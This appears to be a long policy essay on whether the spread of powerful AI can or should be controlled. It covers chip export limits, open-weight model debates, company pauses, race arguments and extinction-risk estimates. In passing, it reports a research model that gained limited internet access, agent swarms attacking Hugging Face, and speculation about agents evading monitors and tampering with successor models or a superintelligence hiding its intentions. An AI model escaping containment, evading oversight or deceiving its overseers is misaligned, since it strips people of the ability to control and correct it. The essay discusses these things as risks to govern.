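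Huawei is particularly short of advanced memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. This counts against the common objection that smuggling makes export limits pointless.

Two legal routes around the limits matter more. Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Horinger's capacity and nearly equal to Colossus 2's. The United States could also sell China the chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give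 China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The bottleneck is real, but it restricts China only as far as the countries that control the chips choose to use it.

Renting partly explains why Chinese models are only months behind even though computing power is so unequal. Another reason is probably that following is easier than leading, because the follower already knows that a goal is achievable and which approaches failed. A follower can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. AISI's tests measured how well one copy of a model works, not how many copies its owner can run. A country short of chips could have a model that hacks as well as last winter's best and still be unable to run 10,000 copies of it, or to conduct as many research experiments as its rival.

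### What "inevitable" can mean

People who call the spread of powerful AI inevitable may conclude that control is impossible, that it can only delay the spread, or that one country's restraint is useless. The evidence for these three claims differs a lot.

Controlling weights that a developer has already published is close to impossible, but control of a closed model can be very effective. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, as Khawam recounts. This was hardly careful policy, but it shows that a government can stop people from using a frontier model almost at once. Governments can also control models that nobody has trained yet, at least while training them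 takes a conspicuous building full of scarce chips.

The claim that control can only delay the spread of powerful AI is much better supported, at least where the concern is misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that resilience should come first, because nonproliferation gains a few months at most. But many useful protections only delay. Manufacturers rate some safes by how many minutes they resist a burglar's tools, and bank managers buy them because the police may arrive in that time. The value of a few months' delay depends on what people do with it.

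The claim that one country's restraint is useless is stronger for some kinds of restraint than for others. Hedlin applies it persuasively to a possible American ban on open-weight models. Most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese, so a ban would remove few of them and leave other countries to build on China's. The claim is weaker for a slowdown at the frontier. If much of the followers' progress comes from copying the leader, slowing the leader also slows them, though nobody has measured by how much. The claim is mostly wrong about loss of control. A company cannot lose control of a dangerous model it does not train, so each developer that holds back removes one possible source of an accident, whatever other companies do.

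### What a delay is worth

Suppose that defenders fix a constant share r of the remaining weak systems each month. After n months they have fixed

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

of the original total.

| Delay | Fixed at 10% a month | Fixed at 1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 34% | 4% |
| 6 months | 47% | 6% |
| 12 months | 72% | 11% |
| 24 months | 92% | 21% |

A six-month delay therefore helps defenders who work quickly but does almost nothing for those who don't. Slow defenders would need more than five years to achieve what fast ones achieve in six months. A government that had to choose between extending a six-month delay and speeding up slow defenders would usually do better with the second, which is Kapoor and Narayanan's argument for resilience expressed in numbers. But the formula also shows that each measure makes the other more valuable. Given a second six months, fast defenders would fix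 another quarter of all the weak systems, while slow ones would fix about another 6%.

Assuming a constant rate is optimistic, because defenders tend to fix the easy systems first and some old equipment can't be fixed at all. But if open-weight models always trail closed ones by six months, defenders get six months with every new generation of closed models before attackers can download an equivalent. A control that preserves the lag therefore helps with each generation, and the drop in AISI's estimate of the lag since 2025 means defenders get less time with each one.

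People who worry about loss of control value delay for a different reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because that year's models could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

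This is reasonable, but if researchers learn most from the models closest to the dangerous ones, there will always be a case for waiting for the next model before slowing down. Amodei thinks there is no time left to wait. He fears that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet.

### Three earlier controls

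In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the lower number partly to the difficulty of enriching uranium. A bomb can use plutonium instead, but that is also hard to obtain. They also stress that nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy, a permanent inspectorate and military confrontation. It slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it, and few people call it useless for that reason.

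Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Large data centres are even easier to find than enrichment plants. Epoch AI could estimate Horinger's capacity from the cooling towers on its roofs, though its upper estimate is four times its lower one. But satellite images can't show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or recommending videos. Chips also differ from uranium in that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI falls as methods improve, while the amount of uranium in a bomb stays much the same. A limit on chips therefore weakens over time unless governments keep tightening it.

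The United States had less success with encryption. In the 1990s it treated strong encryption software as a munition, so companies could export only weakened versions. It opened a criminal investigation of Phil Zimmermann, a programmer whose encryption program had spread abroad over the internet. Protesters printed the code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts to argue that it was absurd to try to stop it at a border. After defeats in court, the government dropped most of the limits by 2000. Many websites still supported the weakened versions in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick the sites into using them.

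Encryption had no physical bottleneck, because the mathematics was public and foreign programmers could write their own software and run it on an ordinary computer. Published model weights are similar, although running the largest models takes expensive hardware. Training a frontier model is different, because it takes far more than public mathematics and an ordinary computer. Lawful businesses also needed encryption to trade online, which turned powerful companies against the controls, and the same is happening with AI.

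Scientists themselves imposed the third control. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, they complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. American health officials issued formal guidelines the following year.

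The moratorium did not need a bottleneck, but it had other advantages. Few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public funding agencies that could punish them for breaking the moratorium, and no one was yet selling products. It also lasted only about seven months and had the clear purpose of giving scientists time to agree on rules. A pause in AI could be short and have a clear purpose too, but it could not easily avoid conflicting with commercial interests, since a leading AI company would be giving up billions of dollars in revenue.

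These three cases suggest that technologies spread at very different rates depending on what governments and scientists do, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim that AI's spread is inevitable. They don't settle what would happen with AI, partly because AI combines features of all three.

### The race argument

President Trump gave the best-known recent statement of the race argument at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. He said that "whoever wins Superintelligence wins", that the United States leads China "by a lot", and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution, according to *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (Innocent, 2026). He also rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and compared AI's critics to people who warn about climate change, according to *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with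 climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, found no official transcript at the time and noted that outlets' versions of his remarks differ in places.

The race argument fits badly with the claim that AI will spread within months whatever anyone does, because if everyone soon catches up, the winner's advantage won't last. Recursive self-improvement could reconcile the two by turning a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close. But people who expect that also have the most reason to fear losing control of the resulting AI. Trump's claim of a large lead also weakens the race argument, since a country that is far ahead has less need to hurry.

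Whether a country should race depends on how bad it would be to lose. Let winning be worth 1, losing v, and a disaster that ruins both sides 0. If d is the chance of disaster and w the chance of winning when there is none, the expected value is

(1 − d) × (w + (1 − w)v).

Suppose that the leading country has w = 0.8 and d = 0.2 if both sides race, and w = 0.5 and d = 0.15 if it slows down alone. If losing is worth 0.5, racing yields 0.72 and slowing 0.64, so it should race. If losing is worth 0.9, racing yields 0.78 and slowing 0.81, so it should slow down even if its rival doesn't. And if both sides slow down, so that w stays at 0.8 and d falls to 0.05, the leader does better than in either of those cases, whichever value losing has. (The numbers are invented. The real dispute is over v, and over how much one side's restraint lowers d.)

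Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, made a similar point in her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She objects that people assume an arms race without checking what each side would gain or lose by racing. Someone who expects the winner to lose control of the AI gains nothing by winning, so they have a selfish reason to slow down. Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have held back for long periods, including human cloning, genetic engineering of babies and nuclear power. Countries often held back without a treaty, although some of these technologies might have made them more competitive.

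Grace's examples refute the idea that people always build whatever is profitable, but they are less useful for predicting what will happen with AI. Cloned babies never had large numbers of waiting customers, and public revulsion did much to prevent human cloning. Grace was also writing weeks after ChatGPT appeared, before investors had committed trillions of dollars to data centres. The option she describes still exists, but that investment has made it much harder to choose.

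Governments in a race can also cooperate on safety. Two days after his speech, Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits the White House with arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline does not slow AI development in either country, but it suggests that the two governments think some agreement is possible.

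### Pacing, and the companies' own pauses

Amodei accepts part of the race argument. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants to slow frontier development instead. In September he proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He also proposed that the United States seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators that access. Amodei's November essay adds an outline for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

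The plan relies heavily on export controls, because they protect the lead that a slowdown would use up. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but AISI estimates that open-weight models are only four to seven months behind in hacking. The real lead may be longer, since the companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and a shortage of chips may hold China back more as models grow. If it isn't longer, democracies could not take the extra year or two on their own without giving up the lead, and the plan would depend on the agreement with China, which Amodei himself says would be hard to verify.

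Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the danger worse. He denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. He objects to letting the industry police itself, noting that Anthropic is ahead in the commercial race and that a company in the lead may like a rule that keeps everyone at a steady pace. The favourable responses to Amodei's proposal from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman are encouraging but don't commit either of them to anything.

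By then OpenAI had already paused some work. According to Axios, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning on 18 August 2026. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

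These pauses disprove the crudest version of the inevitability argument, that competition makes it impossible for a leading company to stop even briefly. Like the recombinant DNA moratorium, they had a definite purpose, and OpenAI changed its practices before resuming. But the second pause lasted only 11 days, less than a tenth of the shortest lag AISI measured, so it put little of OpenAI's lead at risk. OpenAI was also fixing its own containment, which a company might do purely to protect itself.

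Competitors could have kept training during the pauses, and a company that stops for 11 days learns almost nothing about whether others would join it for a year. To find out, companies would have to make their pauses conditional on each other's, with evaluators inside each laboratory to confirm that training had stopped.

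## The argument that powerful AI should spread widely

If governments could enforce a licence, or companies could verify each other's pauses, control would no longer be futile. Some critics would still object, because they want powerful AI to spread. They dispute premise 4, that controls have acceptable downsides. Some value wide access in itself, and others think it makes people safer.

Most people who argue that powerful AI should spread widely are defending open-weight models. But people can have access to a model without its weights being published, as anyone can use ChatGPT without having a copy of it. An argument for cheap and general access is therefore not enough by itself to support publishing the weights.

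### The open letter of July 2026

The AI industry made its fullest case for publishing model weights in an open letter dated 24 July 2026, while the Trump administration was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt (2026) writes that Nvidia put the letter together, whereas Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including both companies, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. Microsoft's final copy also lists Amazon and SpaceX. More than 270 organisations had signed by the time Microsoft closed the list, but Anthropic had not.

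OpenAI's signature was unexpected because Axios had reported on 22 July that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Signing a general letter commits a company to very little, so the signature is weak evidence that OpenAI changed its mind. Some signatories, such as Nvidia, profit when open models spread.

The signatories concede that developers can't control model weights after publishing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They oppose "premature restrictions" and want protections tied to demonstrated harms. They don't specify what a model would have to be able to do for a restriction to no longer be premature, which is their critics' main question.

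### Price, progress and concentrated power

The investor Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made an early version of this argument in two 2023 essays. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he predicted that every child would have an endlessly patient AI tutor and argued that the law should let open-source AI spread freely. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* adds that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths. This is a serious point, but any deaths that AI causes have to be counted too, and a hospital can use a life-saving model without anyone publishing its weights.

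Publishing a model's weights lowers the price of using it. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model to customers, and competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) explains. In September the best open-weight model cost 60% as much as the best closed one and scored three points lower on a general index of capability, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla also describes two uses that no large company would have found profitable and that don't need anything close to a frontier model. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

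One argument for spreading powerful AI widely is that a few companies should not decide who may use an essential technology and for what. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes how Anthropic changed a model's behaviour without telling users, then reversed course after researchers objected. He is less troubled by the decision than by the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, compares people who own their AI to free yeomen and people who rent it to serfs.

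Owning a copy of a model protects a user from the developer's rules and price rises, but it doesn't make the user a rival to the developer. Alexander notes that people with an open-weight model can use it but can't improve on it as a frontier laboratory would, because that takes enormous computing power. Publishing weights therefore limits the power a developer gets from controlling access to its model, but does much less to limit the power it gets from being far ahead in AI development.

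### Safety research and reliance on a single model

Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works internally, and if the weights are open, they don't need the developer's permission. The letter's signatories expect outsiders to find and fix flaws in open models, as happens with open-source software. Masnick adds that developers of open software have historically patched flaws faster than those who relied on secrecy.

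The comparison with software fails when a flaw needs fixing. A bank wants to replace flawed software, but a criminal whose model answers his questions will keep using it after a safer version comes out. Finding a hole in an open-weight model's safeguards therefore helps the developer with the next release but doesn't fix existing copies. The research is still valuable because governments and developers learn from it what to worry about. Closed developers can offer outsiders similar access, though a company that chooses its own examiners can avoid those likely to cause it trouble.

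The signatories also warn that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". Suppose ten hospitals rely on the same model, which has a 2% chance of a serious hidden fault. There is then a 2% chance that all ten fail together. If each hospital uses a different model with the same chance of a fault, and the faults are independent, the chance that at least one fails rises to about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰), but the chance that all ten fail is negligible. This is better because nine working hospitals can take the tenth's patients.

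For misuse the same sum points the other way. An attacker needs only one model that will help, so ten models with independent weaknesses give him an 18% chance of finding one where a single model would give him 2%. Variety protects people who depend on AI and exposes people whom others attack with it. (Real faults are not fully independent, since developers train on similar data and on each other's outputs. Several competing closed models would also provide some variety.)

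### National independence and freedom to publish

In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide, which showed foreign customers how exposed they were to US decisions. The Next Web calls the order the first export control aimed at specific AI models rather than chips. The US has since lifted it, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), but nobody abroad could have prevented it. Customers who have downloaded a model can keep running it even if its country of origin later restricts access.

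Many governments back AI projects that build on open weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose how they build their models, 23 start at least partly from existing open weights.

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, however, so CFG, a European think tank, warns that Europe could exchange one dependency for another. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites Reuters in reporting that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai by July to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, possibly even by barring public release (CNAS, 2026). A proposal for export controls followed in October. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke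 argues that Beijing isn't stopping the outflow of models yet but is making clear that it can. If China cut off access, a country that depends on Chinese models would keep the copies it has but lose the next generation, which would probably hurt within a year at the current rate of progress.

Freedom to publish is a different kind of argument, because a person can claim a right to publish without showing that publication does any good. This right has limits. In 1979 an American judge temporarily barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. American courts allow such orders only in extreme circumstances, so the right would protect most models well, but it would give much less protection to a model that could help kill millions. A model's weights also do more than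 inform a reader, because a computer can run them.

### Anthropic's position and its critics

Three days after the letter, Amodei set out Anthropic's position. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says the company has never advocated banning them. He argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would rather tighten limits on chip sales, crack down on industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agrees with the signatories about access and customer control, and partly about competition, but doubts that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers.

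Masnick thinks Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models but wants to ban everything that makes good ones possible. Masnick asks what a crackdown on distillation would add, apart from protection against cheaper competitors, if tests catch dangerous capabilities regardless of how a model acquired them.

The main fear in Amodei's statement is that an authoritarian state will build more powerful models than the United States. Distillation helps such a state catch up, and a model trained secretly for an army would never go through an American test. But this is an argument about which country should lead. The law firm Mishcon de Reya observes that it may be correct as American policy without being an argument about safety.

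Masnick's second objection, that compulsory testing favours companies rich enough to afford the paperwork, is harder to answer. Amodei welcomes proposals that exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities. That would protect small developers only until they built a model capable enough to lose the exemption.

Alexander points to an ambiguity in Amodei's endorsement of open-weight models, which covers only "models that don't have dangerous capabilities." The industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so the endorsement may soon exclude the best of them. Someone could then support open weights in principle while opposing every important release. That position isn't necessarily inconsistent, but Anthropic would need to specify what counts as dangerous before developers could tell which models the endorsement covers.

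### The strategic case for American open models

Developers who want a model they can run and change increasingly start with a Chinese one, DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen. In their brief for the Manhattan Institute, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer attribute the Chinese lead partly to American companies releasing open models too irregularly for anyone to plan around. They also cite tests in which Chinese models were far easier than American ones to trick into ignoring their safeguards.

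American laboratories want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats. Under one proposal, a laboratory that used the exemption would in return have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

Hedlin would instead have the government set criteria for performance and safety, and promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models met them. He also thinks the United States would negotiate more credibly with China if it had its own frontier open-weight models, because otherwise a proposal to limit such models would look like a pretext for damaging a competitor.

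A more combative August article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) rejects both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. It recommends gathering better evidence while the United States acts directly to weaken China's AI developers.

These arguments don't support unrestricted release. The Manhattan Institute's and Hedlin's plans both make safety a condition, so a model that failed the evaluation would presumably stay closed, or at least earn its developer nothing. The strategic case is mostly about who supplies the open-weight models the world will use anyway.

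### Irreversible releases and the single attacker

When people are unsure how dangerous a model is, they have a reason to wait for better tests even if publishing it would probably do more good than harm. Publication can't be undone, whereas people would lose only a few months' benefits if the delay proved unnecessary.

Safeguards built into a model don't solve the problem, because users can train them away. Hedlin hopes that researchers will find ways to remove dangerous abilities altogether, and Amodei mentions work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable parts. If these methods withstood determined retraining, the objection would be much weaker. They seem more promising for biology, where a developer might leave out specialised knowledge, than for hacking, which uses the same skills as ordinary programming.

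No company can moderate what open-weight image models produce when they run offline on a user's own device. A speaker in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* reports the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that offenders prefer open models for making sexual images of children.

Wide release also increases the number of people of whom only one has to be malicious. If each user independently has a probability q of causing a catastrophe with the model, the chance that at least one of n users does so is

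1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is one in a million, the chance of at least one attack is about 0.1% with a thousand users and 63% with a million. The good conduct of the other 999,999 doesn't cancel out the attack. This value of q is invented. Because q combines willingness with ability, it is practically zero for a model that can't help anyone cause a catastrophe, so the formula gives no reason to restrict the cassava model.

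Alexander accepts that open-weight models can't stay aligned, since anyone can retrain them, but he would still wait to restrict them. He reasons that AI will make bioterrorism twice as deadly before making it a thousand times as deadly, and that governments will react furiously to the first small attack. He would rather save political effort for the danger of a superintelligence, which would hide its intentions until it was too late to respond.

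He concedes that AI may improve so fast, and attempts may be so rare, that no small attack comes before a large one. Even if a small attack did come first, a ban afterwards would stop the next release but would not withdraw the model the attacker used. Waiting is reasonable if the first model to cause a shock is still far from being able to cause a catastrophe, and if better tools or further training don't later give it that ability.

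### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom generalised the worry about single attackers in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People have drawn many white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and some grey ones, which do both good and harm. They have not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

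Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make it extremely likely that civilisation will be devastated, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no global authority can solve the hardest problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

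His "easy nukes" thought experiment shows what a black ball might be like. Nuclear weapons require uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to produce, but scientists could not have known this before they did the physics. He imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. One resentful person could have destroyed a city, and no government could have kept glass, metal and batteries away from everybody.

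The thought experiment refutes the idea that useful knowledge must always be safe to share, since human survival after 1945 depended partly on a lucky fact about physics. It doesn't show that AI is a black ball or that AI could help people find and use one. Either claim needs separate evidence.

Bostrom considers much stronger global governance and policing that prevents attacks. His most extreme example is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that constantly transmits video and sound, AI screens the recordings, and officials review anything suspicious. He doesn't recommend building it now and acknowledges it could serve a tyranny.

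Critics object that this remedy is itself a catastrophic danger. A government that saw everything could crush opposition before it formed, and might never lose power. Whoever ran the monitoring AI would also have more control over other people than any chatbot company has. These dangers are a very good reason not to build the panopticon, but the world could still be vulnerable, as the hypothesis claims, and have no acceptable complete remedy.

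The objection is also relevant to when a government should intervene. Before anyone publishes a dangerous model's weights, the government has to supervise a few companies, but afterwards it can only watch the people who might use a copy. Someone who fears mass surveillance therefore has a reason to want a model that could cause a catastrophe kept unpublished, as long as someone can hold the supervisors to account.

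### Which grounds would survive catastrophic capabilities

If evaluators established that a model would let one person kill millions, and that defenders could not use it to prevent this, the case for publishing the model would depend on whether anything else could supply the same benefits.

| Ground | Would weaker open-weight models supply it? | Alternative to publishing the dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
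| Cheap access and progress | Mostly | Subsidised access with safeguards |
| Less concentrated power | Partly | Competing developers, outside inspection, legal limits on the owner |
| Independent safety research | Partly | Secure access for vetted outsiders |
| No single flawed model | Mostly | Several closed models |
| National independence | Partly | Models owned jointly by several governments |
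| Freedom to publish | Mostly | None |

The arguments from price and variety support the open release of weaker models, but little more. Safety research is a stronger reason to release powerful models widely, because researchers may need to study the dangerous model itself, but a few hundred researchers could do that in secure facilities.

Concern about concentrated power becomes more pressing as AI grows more capable, because anyone who alone held a very powerful model might dominate everyone else. That is still a reason to restrain the model's owner, but publishing the model would be a strange way to do it. Publication would give the model to would-be mass murderers as well as the public, and the owner would still have far more computing power than either. A government that distrusts foreign suppliers faces the same problem, since publishing a model to secure its own copy would also give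 one to its enemies. Freedom to publish would still matter, but hardly enough to outweigh millions of deaths.

The supposition excludes one important case, in which defenders gain more from the model than attackers do. Wide release could then reduce deaths, so the question of who gains more has to come before any appeal to openness.

Real decisions are harder because most models haven't been shown to be either harmless or catastrophic. Tiered release, a central theme of *Beyond the Binary* (2026), is one way to handle these uncertain cases. China, the main home of open-weight AI, may be moving in this direction too. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect basic models to remain free to publish, frontier models to face a security review, and the most sensitive models to stay inside the country.

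### The models that companies keep to themselves

Some people who fear AI a great deal don't consider open-weight models the main problem. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who works at a company that serves such models, worries most about recursive self-improvement. According to the post, open-weight models are not yet capable enough for that, and the companies outside the frontier lack the computing power, so stopping frontier development would not require a ban on open weights. On this view, a person can support the strictest special control on the leading laboratories and still oppose any control on publishing model weights.

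Employees of those laboratories have a related concern. Willison reports that on 28 July staff at frontier companies issued a statement with 1,324 signatures, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research.

Outsiders have difficulty judging laboratories' internal models. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton uses a METR chart to compare the models available to most Anthropic employees with those available to the public. From late February to late September 2026, the internal models were ahead by an average of about five points on a capability index. Brinton would restrict laboratories to publicly released models in their own research.

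The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar proposal in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026). Amodei had suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop a better one. Patel would also require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days first. He expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, because releasing a model takes work that a company racing towards superintelligence would rather avoid. A public release would let outsiders discover problems and stop one company from pulling far ahead in secret. Patel wants safeguards on the public version and doesn't ask companies to release its weights, so his plan would spread access while leaving them able to withdraw it.

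He argues that a model too dangerous for the public is certainly too dangerous to use for building its successor. This is convincing for misalignment, because an agent that evades its monitors could do the most lasting damage where it can tamper with the next model. It is less convincing for misuse. Some members of the public will try thousands of prompts to get help with a weapon, but few of a laboratory's vetted researchers would, so a model could be acceptable for them to use and still unsafe to release.

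Open-weight models also remain a concern, even if internal models are concerning too. If open-weight models stay only months behind the frontier, anyone may later be able to download a model that can do roughly what laboratories' private models can do today.

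## The argument that the stakes are too large to ignore

Nobody knows what will result from the models that laboratories keep private. Supporters of this argument want governments to act anyway, because the possible harm is so large.

### Expected loss

The simplest version of the argument multiplies the probability of a harm, p, by its size, H:

expected loss = p × H.

About eight billion people are alive today. If AI has a 0.01% chance of killing all of them, the expected loss is 800,000 lives, and if the chance is 10%, it is 800 million. A control that reduced the risk by a tenth would save an expected 80,000 lives in the first case and 80 million in the second. This thousandfold difference comes entirely from the probability, which nobody can measure well.

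A government doesn't need to know p exactly, however. If a control removes a fraction r of the danger and does as much harm as C deaths, for instance by delaying new medicines, it is worth having when

p > C / (r × H).

Suppose that r is a tenth and C is one million. The threshold is then 0.125%. People who put the danger at 1% and people who put it at 20% should both want this control, so they needn't settle which of them is right. Someone who puts it at 0.01% should oppose it. (The values of r and C are invented, and they are hard to estimate too.)

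### Recent estimates and what they rest on

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and said of the probability, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* notes that he considers the risk from existing models low but worries about future systems that could improve themselves.

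Other well-known people give very different estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun thinks such a disaster is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives a number like this is "really just making a wild guess".

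Some of these people are estimating the chance of extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. In a study described by the University of Queensland (2026), experts thought that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody acts to reduce them over the next five years. But a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy would each have counted as a catastrophe. A 10% chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 100,000 lives, compared with about 800 million for a 10% chance of extinction.

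Surveys with fixed definitions are easier to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the views of an expert panel in May and June 2026. Four years earlier, the institute ran a tournament in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. AI Impacts' *FAQ* summarises a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

| Forecasters | Outcome caused by AI | Median estimate |
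|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or something similar | 5% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 10% |

The outcome in the last two rows falls well short of extinction, but it still implies an expected loss of at least 16 million lives if progress is slow and 80 million if it is rapid. "Slow" means AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and "rapid" means it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

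Individual estimates vary widely around the medians. The middle half of AI experts in 2022 gave answers from 0.25% to 12%, and months of argument changed few minds. In a smaller project by the Forecasting Research Institute, people worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while sceptics put it at 0.12%. The first group should adopt the hypothetical control above without hesitation, but the sceptics' estimate is just below the threshold for adopting it.

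The wording of a question can affect risk estimates even more than the respondent's expertise. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a survey in which members of the public gave AI a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The researchers then mentioned that a person has a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which reduces the expected loss from 160 million lives to about 270. AI researchers' answers varied less in 2023, when four versions of the question produced medians of 5% or 10%, but those versions were much more alike than the two given to the public.

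Past accuracy doesn't show whether to believe superforecasters or experts about extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters have since underestimated AI's abilities more than experts have, but predicting extinction takes a different skill from predicting AI test scores.

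### Precaution against irreversible harm

Some supporters of control avoid estimating the probability of catastrophe by comparing the two ways a government could be wrong. If it restricts AI and the danger is not real, it can lift the restriction, though people will have lost some years of benefits. If it does nothing and the danger is real, there may be nobody left to correct the mistake. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

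*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that closing a border does the most good before a virus has spread, when officials know least about it. The case for a drastic measure can therefore weaken as the evidence improves, because by then the measure no longer works.

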